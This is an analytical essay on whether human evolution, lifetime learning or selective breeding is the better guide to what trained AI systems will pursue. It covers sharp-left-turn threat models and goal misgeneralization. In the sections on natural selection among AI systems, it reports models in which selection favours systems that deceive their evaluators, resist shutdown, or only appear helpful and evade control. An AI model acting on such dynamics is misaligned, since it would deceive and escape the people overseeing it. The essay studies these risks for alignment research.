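In *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence* (2023), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz doesn't find the idea of separate training runs reassuring. He argues that if a system's goals depend entirely on the details of its training, developers who keep changing the data, methods and abilities of their systems should expect those goals to keep changing too.

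### Lifetime learning as a rival comparison

Pope thinks any human comparison for AI training should be with how one person's experiences lead to that person's values. Gradient descent and lifetime learning both change the system that does the thinking. Human learning also provides much more evidence, because our species evolved only once, whereas billions of people have learned their values in different circumstances, and researchers can watch children doing it today. In 2022, when predicting how an AI's values will relate to its training, he gave roughly 60% of the weight to human learning, 4% to evolution, and the rest to other evidence. He later moved much of that weight to results from machine learning. In his 2023 essay he adds that he considers human learning far more informative than evolution, but not especially informative in itself.

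If this comparison holds, what a system comes to value should be fairly closely connected to what it found rewarding. Someone who grew up with dogs and loved them probably wouldn't want a future without dogs, and Pope thinks this would still be true if we gave that person enormous power. Similarly, an AI that was rewarded for helping people might still value helping them as it became more capable.

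Most people would refuse to press a button that flooded their brain with as much reward as it can register but also killed a member of their family. In that sense, people are misaligned with their own reward systems, as Pope acknowledges. The comparison still supports the weak version of the argument from evolution, because even a single lifetime of learning produces goals other than reward. It gives less support to the idea that those goals will be drastically different from anything that earned a reward.

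Human learning is hard to use as a success story because we judge its results by human values. Human learning produces those values, so the results look acceptable to us. Parents and teachers who try to pass on particular values are a better test of how reliably training gives a system the values that someone else intended. Some children of devout parents, for example, keep the faith and others abandon it. A long history of selection in a social species also shaped the brain's reward system, and an AI's reward has no such history unless developers manage to supply a substitute.

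### Designing a learner from scratch

Byrnes's objection in his 2021 essay was about how people would go about building AGI. He thought that the comparison with evolution made three assumptions:

- An automated outer process searches for an inner algorithm.
- The outer process does most of the design work, while the people who started it don't understand what it has found.
- The inner algorithm is intelligent by itself, without further help from the outer process, just as people can answer a question without waiting for their descendants to evolve.

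Byrnes expected AGI to satisfy any two of these but not all three. One reason was the history of engineering, in which the Wright brothers, for example, took ideas from soaring birds but didn't breed thousands of generations of aeroplanes. Another was that people had invented all the well-known learning algorithms themselves. Automated search works best for programs that need little computation but are very complicated, such as one that recognises trucks in photographs, whereas a learning algorithm may need weeks on a supercomputer but rests on a few simple principles. Byrnes therefore expected engineers to write the learning algorithm and choose its rewards, and the system to go on learning as it worked, much as people do.

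Today's large language models fit his three assumptions better than he expected AGI to. People wrote the training method, but gradient descent found the procedures inside the network, which researchers still only partly understand. A trained model can also work on a long task without any change to its parameters. This restores some of the likeness to evolution. But the parameters are still unlike a genome, because they already contain the model's knowledge, while a genome builds a learner that has to start from almost nothing.

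In *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse* (2025), Byrnes still accepted evolution as an existence proof, but agreed with Pope that it was too unlike AI training to tell us much more. He thought a small change to the story would answer the two-level objection. He replaced evolution with an imaginary demigod called Ev, who designed human beings 100,000 years ago and wanted each of them to have high inclusive fitness.

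In this thought experiment, evolution is a designer called Ev who starts from scratch. She gives people a powerful learning algorithm, then adds punishments such as pain, which teaches them to avoid injury, and rewards such as sweetness, which draws them to nourishing food. She tries out a few groups in Africa, makes some adjustments and is satisfied with the results. Then she leaves them alone until 2025.

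When Ev comes back, she finds people who care intensely about Jupiter's position or the exact design of a tattoo. Some dislike the drives she gave them and take drugs to suppress their appetites. She had wanted them to explore their surroundings, and now they explore imaginary worlds in video games without leaving the house. Like an AI developer, she wrote the learning algorithm and chose the rewards, and her creations still surprised her.

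We can't learn from the story how bad the surprises would be. Byrnes points out that Ev is fictional, so we can give her any purpose that would have led her to design the same people. If they replaced their DNA with a sturdier molecule, she might be delighted or horrified, depending on the purpose we chose. Her people's history is also human history retold, so it doesn't give us a second case. None of the people Ev tested had a concept of fitness, so she could not have made fitness their explicit goal. Developers might be able to do something similar with a language model by using its concept of what the developers want.

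Ev also went away for 100,000 years, whereas developers can test an AI before its release and watch it afterwards. Byrnes thinks that supervision during use would matter more than testing before release, because the tests can't include situations that the AI will create through its own discoveries. But he doubts that companies will keep supervising closely once AI systems can do whole jobs by themselves.

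### Culture and the sharp left turn

Soares's "sharp left turn" depends on speed as well as goals. Our ancestors spent hundreds of thousands of years making stone tools, then went from farming to Moon landings in about ten thousand years, with brains that had hardly changed. If evolution produced something that suddenly began improving much faster than evolution could improve it, gradient descent might do the same.

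Pope thinks that this happened for a reason peculiar to evolution. Most animals learn a great deal during their lives, and nearly all of it disappears when they die. Only their genes carry over, with slight changes in how common each allele is. Human culture allowed some of the learning to survive. Pope supposes that a brain updates itself twice a second and that a generation lasts 20 years:

2 × 60 × 60 × 24 × 365 × 20 ≈ 1.2 billion updates

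Evolution makes one update in the same time. If only one part in 10,000 of what each generation learns passes into culture, culture still gains roughly 100,000 updates' worth (1.2 billion divided by 10,000), and would therefore advance about 100,000 times as fast as the genes.

The figure is a rough illustration. Nobody knows how to compare a change in one brain with a generation of natural selection, though Pope thinks the brain's updates are probably better. The share that culture keeps is also a guess, and the figure depends heavily on it. If it were one part in a billion, culture would be only slightly faster than evolution.

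Pope sees no comparable reserve of wasted learning in AI. A company with a fixed amount of computing power gets the best results by spending most of it on one large network, rather than training and discarding millions of small ones. OpenAI predicted some aspects of GPT-4's performance from models that used a thousandth to a ten-thousandth as much computation. Companies usually train each new model from scratch, but each uses so much more computation than the last that reusing all the earlier work wouldn't cause an enormous jump. *A Lens on the Sharp Left Turn* (2025) calls the unused learning in animals' lives "slack" and reports Pope's view that current AI methods have no equivalent.

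Pope illustrates the argument with a parable about cars. Some engineers want to build very reliable cars, and someone warns them that these may explode, because those of an earlier company, EVO-Inc., sometimes did. The engineers investigate and find that EVO-Inc. is run by insane space clowns, who had fitted landmines as hubcaps. Other carmakers can learn almost nothing from this except not to use landmines. Pope says that AI developers would have to do three equally foolish things to repeat what happened in human evolution: build an inner learner whose objective leaves out human values, give it billions of times more optimising power than the outer process, and let it run without supervision.

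Mowshowitz thinks these conditions are much too strict. In his view, it makes no difference whether developers create the inner learner on purpose, and the learner needn't be billions of times more powerful to escape their control. He replies to the parable that if EVO-Inc. had dominated the market and built the best cars in the world, its landmines would give us reason to worry about whether we can trust carmakers. He also argues that if civilisation had developed steadily over millions of years and people had consciously tried to maximise their fitness, we would surely be more optimistic about AI, so what did happen ought to make us less optimistic.

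Pope answered that the imagined history was close to impossible, because progress was bound to accelerate once culture could preserve what brains learned, whether or not learning systems in general tend to make sudden jumps. Suppose the chance of a jump in human history was 99% if there is such a general tendency and 95% if there isn't. The jump would then be only 1.04 times as likely with the tendency as without it, which is almost no evidence for the tendency. Mowshowitz's argument becomes stronger the more we doubt Pope's explanation about culture. If we put the second chance at 50%, for example, the jump is about twice as likely with the tendency as without it.

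Jan Kulveit, another AI safety researcher, thinks Pope is probably wrong about it. Many animals pass information to their young by means other than genes. Young animals imitate their parents, and beavers inherit dams. In two regions of the monkey cortex, about 10% of the cells are "mirror neurons", which fire both when the monkey does something and when it sees another do the same. If preserving what brains learned was so valuable, and monkeys had much of what it required, it would be strange if evolution had produced almost none of the benefit before humans.

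Kulveit suggests that the decisive event may have been the start of a second kind of evolution, in which ideas spread from brain to brain and the more successful ones multiplied. Through this process, our ancestors then discovered fire, language and trade between specialists. To illustrate, he imagines a world where reciting a certain string of 128 bits casts a spell that raises the speaker's fitness by 50%. Our ancestors might have been able to pass on far longer strings for ages without finding that one. Progress there jumps when someone finds the right string, and we couldn't foresee the jump by measuring how much information each generation can pass on.

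He doesn't claim to know that history went this way. He objects that Pope's conclusion begins with "if we understand the mechanism", and we don't. I think this defeats the claim that human history provides no evidence at all for a sharp left turn in AI. The evidence is still weak, though, because an event we don't understand is a poor basis for a forecast. Imitation may also be a weaker channel than Kulveit suggests, since a monkey can copy how another cracks a nut without learning why it works.

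### Learning without a teacher

Byrnes thinks Pope's account of culture leaves out part of how knowledge grows. People have to pass on ideas, but they also have to pick out the good ones and build on them. A group of mathematicians locked in a building for a month with pens and paper would come out knowing more mathematics, even though nobody had given them new data. They could tell which ideas made sense, and they would get better at telling as they went along.

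Byrnes uses "sharp left turn" for the point at which AI systems can do this by themselves in any subject, and he doesn't insist that it will happen suddenly. The danger is that such a system would keep changing its own situation, as people did when they invented contraception and video games and then had to choose whether to use them. Yudkowsky's argument that experience corrects false beliefs but not misplaced goals applies here too, and Byrnes adds that the learner itself causes the distribution shift.

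Pope and the AI researcher Beren Millidge expect good behaviour to generalise further than abilities, because judging an outcome is usually easier than bringing it about. For example, almost everyone opposes making a super-plague, though hardly anyone knows how to make one. An AI that had learned our preferences could therefore apply them to things that neither it nor we can yet do. Byrnes agrees that this would work if the AI's motivation to be helpful were robust. He doubts that the motivation would survive as the AI kept revising its ideas and options, but he is unsure and calls the question open.

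### AI systems that do AI research

In 2023 Pope described AI progress up to then as fast but smooth. He named two ways it could suddenly speed up. AI systems might gather their own new training data, or they might contribute to AI research, with "a sharp upwards kink" around the time they began contributing more than people. Mowshowitz replied that AI systems improving other AI systems would closely resemble people working out how to teach one another, which is how Pope explains the jump in human capabilities.

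When Pope wrote, developers were already using language models to help prepare training data. Models sorted text, and in a method called Constitutional AI, a model rewrites texts and then trains on them. Pope expected any jump from these methods to be smaller than the one culture gave humans, because neither would suddenly release a learner many orders of magnitude faster than anything before it.

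Mowshowitz thinks the jump could be about as sharp. If AI systems could do the work of human researchers, at a computer's speed and in many copies, he would expect them to speed up research for a few years, then carry it on for some months mostly without people. Pope answered that a sharp left turn requires both a fast jump and a breakdown in good behaviour at the same time.

The comparison with evolution mostly doesn't apply to automated AI research, because AI systems that design better AI systems improve the learner itself. Byrnes points out in a discussion below his review that the human equivalent would be early people breeding or engineering more intelligent descendants, which they didn't do. They got from stone tools to nuclear weapons with essentially the same brains. So a sudden gain from automated research would confirm Pope's forecast without confirming the argument from human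 history, and we can look directly at AI companies to estimate how fast that research will go.

The learning that Byrnes worries about is closer to what happened to humans. He expected AI to do well at mathematics, the easiest case, because a computer can check a proof. He was more concerned with subjects like business and military strategy, where no similar check exists. In early 2025 he noted that models trained on problems with known answers had also got better at new problems in science and mathematics, though he had heard that they had become slightly worse at poetry. The more such training carries over to subjects without known answers, the closer AI comes to the kind of learning that set humans apart, and the more relevant the human case becomes.

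Faster research doesn't settle whether good behaviour will keep up with ability. Pope compared eight methods for making AI behave well with eleven recent advances in ability, and expected none of the advances to ruin any of the methods, except those that depend on the details of a network's internal structure. He thought AI systems that refine their own training data were riskier than ones that improve the training code, because a model's values come mostly from its data. He also proposed testing this by picking a method and an advance at random, combining them, and measuring whether the method still works as well. Mowshowitz objects that relying on tests of present systems assumes the answer, because the fear is about abilities they don't have. But new models arrive every few months, so researchers can use such a test to write down a prediction for the next one and soon check it.

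## Selective breeding as a rival comparison

Pope's proposed test relies on people who can try a method on a new model and change course if it fails. Natural selection had nobody in that position, but animal breeders do something similar, so several critics of the argument from evolution think breeding is the better comparison. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, who suggested it in 2022, thought that humans bred for friendliness and a willingness to accept correction would probably show both traits across the whole present range of human behaviour. He found it plausible that, if the cleverest of the friendly humans ran the breeding programme carefully, it would break down only far beyond current human abilities.

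### What developers have that evolution lacked

In his 2025 review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the philosopher William MacAskill accepted that the comparison with evolution gives a layperson the gist of AI training and shows why a system's goals may surprise its makers in new situations. But he thought the comparison was a bad guide to how hard the problem is, because no one was guiding evolution to produce creatures that would pursue fitness in unfamiliar surroundings, whereas AI developers are trying to do the equivalent.

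He listed several other differences. Developers can watch an AI in a wide range of situations, including ones they have designed to make it fail. They can shape a single mind in detail throughout training, while evolution could only select among randomly varied genomes. They can use interpretability tools to translate some of a network's internal activity into terms people understand. They can also train against any general wish to replicate or gain power, which evolution strongly rewarded.

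MacAskill also expects developers to have time to correct mistakes. He pictures them first aligning or controlling an AI slightly weaker than a human, then using its help with a slightly stronger one, and so on. Even so, he has put the risk of catastrophe at roughly 1% to 10%, depending on the definition.

Breeders have some of these advantages, but usually in a weaker form.

| | Natural selection | Animal breeder | AI developer |
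|---|---|---|---|
| Has an intended goal | No | Yes | Yes |
| Chooses the conditions | No | Mostly | Yes, during training |
| Chooses what to reward | No | Yes | Yes |
| Tests unusual situations in advance | No | A few | Many |
| Sees inside | No | Some genetic tests | Some internal activity |
| Can return to an earlier version | No | Rarely | Yes, from saved copies |

The January 2026 essay that proposed selective breeding as a better comparison puts most weight on the choice of rewards. A parent who wants a kind child has to work against the child's brain, which sometimes rewards bullying, cheating or lying. Breeders and developers can choose what to reward, so the essay suggests that training might even produce an AI that behaves better than any human.

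That is too optimistic, because a reward that developers choose can still fail to match what they want. The essay itself points out that if they reward a chatbot for answers users like, they may get one that flatters people or agrees with their delusions.

### Dogs

Dogs are the essay's main example. Breeders selected them for getting on with people, so we can judge the result by how well they do that. Nobody, by contrast, selected humans for wanting fitness. Compared with wolves, dogs have smaller adrenal glands, lower resting levels of the stress hormone cortisol, and a stronger hormonal response to human faces. Dogs of many breeds rarely attack anyone unprovoked.

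Dogs' safety record is good but imperfect. A survey from the early 2000s estimated that dogs bit 4.5 million Americans a year, roughly one bite for every 15 dogs, though they killed at most a few dozen people. We tolerate that rate because a dog can do only limited harm, but the same failure rate would be intolerable in a system that ran a power grid.

Dogs are also an imperfect example of selective breeding. Their ancestors split from wolves at least 15,000 years ago, but most modern breeds date only from the nineteenth century. Much of the early change may have come from natural selection, because wolves that were less afraid of people could eat the scraps around human camps.

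Even modern breeders have less control over temperament than people tend to think. Kathleen Morrill and her colleagues surveyed the owners of more than 18,000 dogs and sequenced the DNA of about 2,000 of the dogs. They reported in 2022 that breed explained only about 9% of the variation in behaviour between individual dogs.

### Foxes bred for tameness

A cleaner test began in Siberia in 1959, when the geneticist Dmitri Belyaev started breeding silver foxes for a single trait, their reaction to people. He began with 30 males and 100 females from fur farms. Experimenters offered each young fox food while trying to stroke it, then scored its response. They didn't train the foxes, and they let no more than about 5% of the males and 20% of the females breed.

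Lyudmila Trut, who ran the experiment after Belyaev's death, described an "elite" class of foxes that whimpered for attention and licked the experimenters like dogs. Elite foxes made up 18% of the pups in the tenth generation, 35% in the twentieth, and 70–80% after about forty years.

Breeders have a simple formula for such progress:

R = h²S

R is the change in the average from one generation to the next, S is how far the chosen parents exceed the average of their own generation, and h² is the heritability that breeders can use. Trut put the heritability of the foxes' reaction to people at about 35%. If the scores follow a bell curve, the tamest 5% of males are on average 2.06 standard deviations above the mean and the tamest 20% of females are 1.40 above, so S is the average of the two, 1.73. The population average should then rise by about 0.6 standard deviations per generation. Ten generations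 at that rate would raise it by six standard deviations, to a level that practically none of the first foxes reached. Real progress slows as selection uses up the useful variation.

In 2020 Kathryn Lord and her colleagues criticised the usual account of this experiment, which says that wild animals became tame within a few decades. The foxes descended from stock on Prince Edward Island in Canada, where farmers had bred foxes since the late nineteenth century. Old photographs show that some of the island's farmed foxes were already tame, and some had white patches.

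Lord and her colleagues also doubted that selection for tameness had produced the floppy ears and other dog-like features that made the experiment famous. Some features were older than the experiment, and others could have spread by chance from the small number of founders. By Trut's own figures, floppy ears were rare even among the tame foxes, at 0.23%, compared with 0.17% among ordinary farm foxes.

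Selection did make the foxes much tamer, so the criticism doesn't overturn the main behavioural result. But it shows that the foxes were already partly tame when the breeding began. The experiment is therefore a poor guide to how quickly one could tame a truly wild animal, though it is more useful for understanding selection that starts with some of the desired behaviour already present. Language models may resemble the farm foxes, because they begin reinforcement learning with habits from human writing.

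### Hens chosen singly and by the cage

Breeding can also go wrong when the breeder measures exactly what he wants. Egg producers want hens that lay well, but if they breed from the best layers in shared cages, they may choose hens that lay more partly because they peck the others and take their food.

Suppose a peaceful hen among peaceful hens lays 200 eggs a year. A bully lays 20 more, but each of her cagemates lays 10 fewer. In a cage of nine with one bully, she lays 220 and the others lay 190 each. A breeder who picks the best layer will pick the bully. If her descendants fill the cages, each hen gains 20 eggs from her own bullying and loses 80 to the other eight, so she lays only 140. A breeder who compares whole cages would breed from the peaceful ones, because each bully lowers her cage's total by 60.

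William Muir, an animal breeder at Purdue University, tried the second method. He housed hens in groups of half-sisters, left their beaks untrimmed, and kept or rejected each group as a whole. The share of hens that died within a year fell from 68% in the second generation to 9% in the third. Yearly egg production per hen housed rose from 91 to 237 over the experiment.

Other conditions may partly explain such a large fall in deaths in one generation. But Muir and a colleague also compared different lines in the same kind of cage, with twelve hens per cage. About 20% of the hens from Muir's line died, compared with 54% of an unselected line and 89% of a commercial line that breeders had selected for individual laying.

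Both kinds of breeder wanted eggs, but one scored individual hens and the other scored whole groups. Scoring groups worked for the same reason that it works to give AI systems their pair's combined payoff in the game of cooperators and defectors. Muir could see the result within a few years.

### A breeder shapes only what he checks

A member of MIRI's staff, speaking for himself, answered the breeding comparison with the example of a tiger's coat. Deer have trouble telling orange from green, so the need to hide from deer did not stop tigers from evolving a bright orange coat that is conspicuous to humans. He likewise expects AI systems to respond to the tests researchers apply and to vary freely in whatever those tests miss.

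Breeders also know that selecting for one trait can change others they didn't choose, because genes that affect one trait often affect another. If two traits are equally heritable and their genetic effects have a correlation of 0.3, selecting for the first moves the second 0.3 times as far, measured in standard deviations. In the fox calculation, an unmeasured trait of this kind would shift by 0.18 standard deviations per generation, or 1.8 over ten generations.

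The MIRI staff member also mentions bulldogs and pugs, whose breeders couldn't produce the faces they wanted without also causing breathing problems. Anyone can hear a pug struggling for breath, so this side effect wasn't hidden, but breeders carried on because buyers liked the flat face. A company that notices a fault in a popular AI product could face similar pressure to keep selling it.

His opponent in the discussion objected to the idea that training picks more or less at random from all the networks that would pass the tests. Gradient descent favours simple solutions, so a network is unlikely to behave well on the test cases and do something very complicated elsewhere. Developers also have Simplicia's billions of examples to train on, while no breeder could get a dog to speak perfect English. On this view, the danger is that developers don't know which examples to choose.

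The MIRI staff member accepted that the preference for simplicity was real but thought it too weak to remove the problem. The two positions are closer than they sound, because a simple rule can still be wrong, as "go to red things" was in the maze. But on the opponent's view, the risk depends on particular gaps in the data, which developers can look for, rather than on the number of possible minds.

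Dog breeders also started with an animal that lives in packs, forms attachments and cares for its young, so they only had to redirect feelings that wolves already had. This objection applies less to the foxes, which hunt alone and are much less sociable than wolves. But foxes are still mammals that care for their young, and there is no record of breeding producing affection in a creature that started with nothing like it. It is disputed whether AI systems start with something like it. Their training text is full of human affection, but learning to describe a feeling may be different from having it or acting on it.

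### Power that no test confers

Breeders have never given an animal much power, so we only know how dogs behave when people feed them, lock the doors and decide which of them will have puppies. The essay on selective breeding considers what superintelligent dogs might do. They might love people and still replace us with ideal owners who never tired of playing with them. The essay adds that breeders would have time to keep correcting the dogs' goals as they made them more intelligent.

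A commenter on the debate about the book argued that developers can't test for this kind of change. Our ancestors went from having few options to remaking their surroundings, and an AI might similarly go from answering questions to running its own factories. Developers could hand over power a little at a time, but the commenter compared this to testing a rebellious general by giving him one battalion after another. Or they could try to make the AI believe that it had a chance to seize power, but that would be like testing a person by convincing him that he was emperor of the galaxy.

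This is the strongest reply to the breeding comparison, because no case in the record of breeding bears on it. Smaller tests still have some value. An AI that steals from a small account when it thinks nobody is watching has revealed something about what it would do with a large one. A few of the tame foxes escaped from the farm for days, and Trut reported that all of them eventually came back. That was a modest test of how they behaved without supervision, but the result was ambiguous because they might have come back only for food. Passing a small test is weaker evidence than failing one, since a system with other goals would also pass if it was waiting for a better opportunity to pursue them.

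### Gillen's defence of the book

Jeremy Gillen, an AI safety researcher, thinks MacAskill answered an argument that the book doesn't make. On Gillen's reading, human evolution and a series of AI examples support only a modest claim: even within one training run, the link between the training environment and the resulting preferences is complicated, and we don't understand it well. The book calls the odd effects in this link "complications". It reaches its strong conclusion by adding further premises:

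- Some complications are hard to spot, and some are hard to remove.
- Some show up only after an AI has done a great deal of learning and deliberation.
- Some show up only after it has reflected on itself and corrected itself, or after it has built new AIs.

Gillen agrees that evolution and AI development differ in the ways MacAskill describes. He accepts that wide testing and interpretability could help developers spot complications, and that detailed shaping and training against a desire for power could help remove them. But he thinks the strange behaviour of current models shows that these methods don't yet work well, and he complains that MacAskill ignored complications that appear late.

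Buck Shlegeris, who runs the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, wasn't convinced. He asked which of MacAskill's points couldn't apply to a single training run. Gillen explained that he meant gradient descent on a fixed training set, with nobody examining the results and making adjustments. Shlegeris replied that the book was never that precise. If its argument covered only this process, he said, the authors needed to explain how it applied to training in practice, and he didn't remember them discussing carefully what happens when developers inspect a half-trained system and correct it. Gillen didn't remember this either, but he thought it mattered little in a book for general readers, who could work out the answer if they accepted that strange goals are hard to detect from behaviour and that fixes often fail in new situations.

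If a model has 20 separate flaws and developers have a 90% chance of finding each one, they have only a 12% chance of finding all 20. Better methods that raise the chance for each flaw to 99% would raise the chance of finding them all to 82%, so MacAskill's list of advantages could make a large difference. But if one of the flaws can't appear until the model has built a successor, behavioural tests before then can't reveal it, however well they detect the other 19.

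Gillen's version is therefore harder to refute than the one MacAskill attacked, but it relies less on human evolution. Contraception is an example of a late departure, but we can't infer from it how many to expect in AI systems whose developers are looking for them. The premises about hidden and late complications need evidence from AI itself.

### Natural selection among AI systems

A separate argument is that natural selection literally acts on AI systems, because they form a population in which some kinds get copied more than others. This argument doesn't depend on any likeness between training and evolution. In this argument, fitness is a property of the AI systems, and a trait spreads if it leads to more copies of the systems that have it, whatever their developers hoped to reward.

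The biologist Richard Lewontin set out three conditions for natural selection: variation, inheritance and differences in reproduction. *The Selfish Machine* describes these as the bare minimum, and uses the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith's idea of a "Darwinian space" to separate clear cases from marginal ones. Cases differ, for example, in how faithfully individuals copy themselves and how smoothly fitness changes with small alterations. Computer viruses are marginal because the most infectious ones survive but often don't mutate.

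Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, argued in 2023 that AI systems would meet Lewontin's conditions for natural selection and that the outcome would be bad for people, even if nobody wanted it. In his view, companies and armies that hand more decisions to AI will tend to beat those that don't, and AI systems that gather resources, deceive people or resist being shut down will tend to outlast those that don't.

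Hendrycks also doubts that the processes that made animals cooperate would protect us. One of these is kin selection, which under Hamilton's rule favours helping when the benefit multiplied by relatedness exceeds the cost. Two copies of one model have a relatedness of 1, so selection can favour help between them whenever the benefit exceeds the cost. People and AI systems have a relatedness of 0, so kin selection would not favour AI systems helping us at a cost to themselves, however much we benefited.

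The philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich replied that selection by people needn't favour selfishness. Dog breeding also meets Lewontin's conditions, yet it made dogs gentler than wolves, because breeders decided which animals had puppies. Even in a ruthless market, AI companies may compete to sell docile and obedient systems, because customers want them. In their view, the more that intelligent agents direct selection, the less it resembles natural selection.

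They agree with Hendrycks about what would happen if AI systems "went feral", meaning that they reproduced and competed without human supervision. Selection for pleasing people stops once people no longer decide who breeds, as has happened with some domestic animals. Dingoes, for example, descend from dogs that people brought to Australia thousands of years ago, and they now live as wild predators.

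People disagree about how close AI has come to this point. Lo and Zhao (2026), in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, argue that families of models already copy themselves through deployment, vary through training, and compete for computing power, money and attention. They cite Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) on this, and also as some of the writers who ask whether humans and AI could be entering a major transition in evolution, a change comparable to single cells joining to form animals. People still make most of the decisions about which models to run, so the process is much closer to selective breeding than to natural selection.

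### AI systems that design their successors

A breeder chooses the parents and leaves the mutations to chance. Harris (2026), in *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, models a population in which people still choose, but the AI systems design their own offspring. The amount of each program n in the next generation is

yₙ(t + 1) = Σₘ Qₙₘ fₘ yₘ(t)

Here yₘ(t) is the amount of program m at time t, fₘ is its fitness (the computing resources people give its descendants), and Qₙₘ is the probability that m designs n as its successor. People control f but not Q. Biological mutations are small and roughly reversible, but an AI might design something completely unlike itself. Harris therefore arranges the programs in an endlessly branching tree where no program recurs.

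Fitness doesn't have to rise in this model, and can fall towards zero if every program designs a slightly worse successor. A program's own fitness matters less than its descendants' fitness. Suppose program A has a fitness of 3 but all its descendants have a fitness of 1, while program B and all its descendants have a fitness of 2. After ten generations, one unit of A has become 3 units and one unit of B has become 1,024. Harris defines a program's lineage exponent as the long-run growth factor of its descendants.

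He proves that average fitness will approach the highest value the programs can reach if fitness has an upper limit and every program has at least some fixed chance of producing a "locked" copy, which makes only copies of itself. The locked copies preserve the fitness the population has already achieved.

Harris then supposes that fitness is the sum of two parts, one from real capability and one from deceiving the people who evaluate the system. He proves that, under the same two conditions, both parts approach their highest reachable values. To see why, suppose two programs each earn 10 units of fitness from capability, and one earns an extra unit by fooling its evaluators. If each makes only copies of itself, the deceptive program's copies will outnumber the honest one's by about 117 to 1 after 50 generations, since 1.1⁵⁰ ≈ 117.

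The result depends heavily on Harris's assumptions that deception gives a system a selective advantage, and that a deceptive system is no worse than an honest one at designing capable successors. If evaluators caught deception often enough to make it a disadvantage, the same mathematics would show selection favouring honesty. But the proof shows that rewarding usefulness more generously isn't enough to prevent deception, because selection continues to favour deception as long as it gives any advantage.

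Harris suggests allocating resources by objective measures, such as performance on a well-defined task, instead of human judgement. Systems might still exploit flaws in the measure, but they would gain nothing from deceiving people. Objective measures would be easiest to apply to work that a computer can check, and hardest to apply to qualities like honesty and good judgement. A population with high average fitness might also still be dangerous, because one badly misaligned program could cause a catastrophe.

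In his model, AI systems also don't communicate with each other or adapt their designs to what people do. Both omissions matter for deception, which in practice would often be a response to particular evaluators.

### When selection favours helping people

Two papers from November 2026 are about how human choices could make selection favour good conduct. In *Alignment by Socialization* (Brennan, Lo and Zhao, 2026), many copies of an AI face the same choice between completing a task and respecting a rule. People reward completing the task in 80% of generations and respecting the rule in the other 20%. Only copies that made the rewarded choice reproduce.

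A copy that always chooses the task has the best individual chance of success, 80%. But if every copy does this, the line disappears the first time people reward the rule. The line grows fastest in the long run if 80% of its copies choose the task and 20% the rule, even though each copy then succeeds only 68% of the time (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2). The plant whose seeds don't all sprout in one year hedges in the same way.

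In general, Brennan and colleagues find that the best share of copies making each choice equals the share of occasions on which people reward it. If people never reward breaking a rule in some situation, selection favours copies that never break it there. If they reward it 5% of the time, because they don't notice or don't mind, selection favours a line in which 5% of copies break it. In a test environment that rewards only the task, selection favours ignoring the rule altogether. These proportions hold exactly only if all the copies face the same outcome at once. When the copies face only part of the risk together, the best share choosing the task in the example rises above 80%.

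Lo and Zhao ask when selection would favour AI systems that help people even though helping reduces their own reproduction. Helpful systems need a reward that goes specifically to them, because general benefits to humanity don't favour them over selfish systems. A richer human population can support both. Lo and Zhao suggest that when a failure strikes many copies at once, people could provide this reward by restoring the helpful systems first.

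In a simplified example, each selfish copy in a line becomes 2 in a normal year, and each helpful copy becomes 1.5. One year in ten, a failure wipes out every copy, and people restore only the helpful ones. A wholly selfish line dies out in the first failure. A wholly helpful line grows about 38-fold in ten years, and a line with 40% helpful copies grows about 79-fold, the most any fixed mixture can achieve. Selection therefore favours a partly helpful line over a wholly helpful or wholly selfish one.

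If about 31% or more of selfish copies can recover on their own after each failure, the best share of helpful copies falls to zero. Lo and Zhao find the same pattern in their fuller model, where helpfulness disappears if AI systems become independent enough or if people can't tell helpful systems from selfish ones well enough. Helpfulness can also persist at a level too low to keep the human population from declining. But if AI systems can't restore themselves at all, they can't drive the human population to zero in the model, because its decline would make them more vulnerable too.

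In this model, direct control requires penalties strong enough to discourage selfish systems, but if the penalties are too strong and the evaluation is imperfect, selection favours systems that merely look helpful or evade control. If people lift the restrictions and don't otherwise favour helpful systems, helpfulness gradually declines. People may also stop making the effort to distinguish helpful systems from selfish ones, since those who leave the checking to others still share the benefits.

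## What trained AI models have turned out to pursue

Foxes, hens and imagined populations of AI systems are only indirect evidence about what a trained AI will pursue. Researchers can now study the AI systems themselves, and *The Evolution Argument Sucks* argues that their findings should replace the comparison with evolution. In the essay's example, the fact that most wars cause fewer than a million casualties is a sensible starting point for guessing how bad the next war will be. But it would be absurd to estimate the casualties of the Russo-Ukrainian war that way, because even poor reports from that war are more informative. The author thinks evolution may have been a reasonable guide to AI in 2005, when people had little else to go on.

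Language models have learned to hold a conversation about as well as most people can, with few signs of pursuing anything. This contradicts the author's expectation in 2015 that any AI capable of remotely intelligent behaviour would probably have goals that people could easily observe, as intelligent animals do.

The usual reply is that the danger comes from systems much more capable than present ones. Mowshowitz objected to Pope that tests of today's models can't settle what an AI would do with abilities those models lack. This is a good reason not to treat a well-behaved model as proof that its successors will behave well. It doesn't make evolution better evidence, though, because humans differ from a future AI in more ways than a present AI does. Researchers can also compare weaker models with stronger ones, and early stages of training with later ones, to see how behaviour is changing.

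### Small agents that learned the wrong goal

In the best-known early experiment, reported in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Lauro Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to run and jump through the levels of a simple platform game. The agent earned a reward for reaching a coin, which was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers then put the coin in other places, the agent still avoided the obstacles skilfully, but it often ran past the coin to the end of the level. It had learned to go to the end, which in training had always taken it to the coin. The agent made this mistake much less often if the researchers had moved the coin in even a small share of the training levels.

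In another of their games, the agent earned rewards for opening chests, each of which required a key. Keys were scarce in training and chests were plentiful. When the researchers reversed this, the agent kept collecting keys long after it had enough to open every chest. This closely resembles the human taste for sugar. In both cases, something useful was scarce during training or selection, so seeking as much of it as possible did no harm until it became abundant.

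Programs that only classify pictures can make the same kind of mistake. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) mentions a program for detecting pneumonia in X-rays that learned to recognise which hospital each X-ray came from.

These cases confirm the weak version of the argument from evolution without relying on evidence from biology. But the game-playing agents were small networks that weren't trained on text, so they had no concept of what their developers wanted. Large language models do have such a concept, and their training has gone wrong in stranger ways.

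### Narrow training that changes conduct broadly

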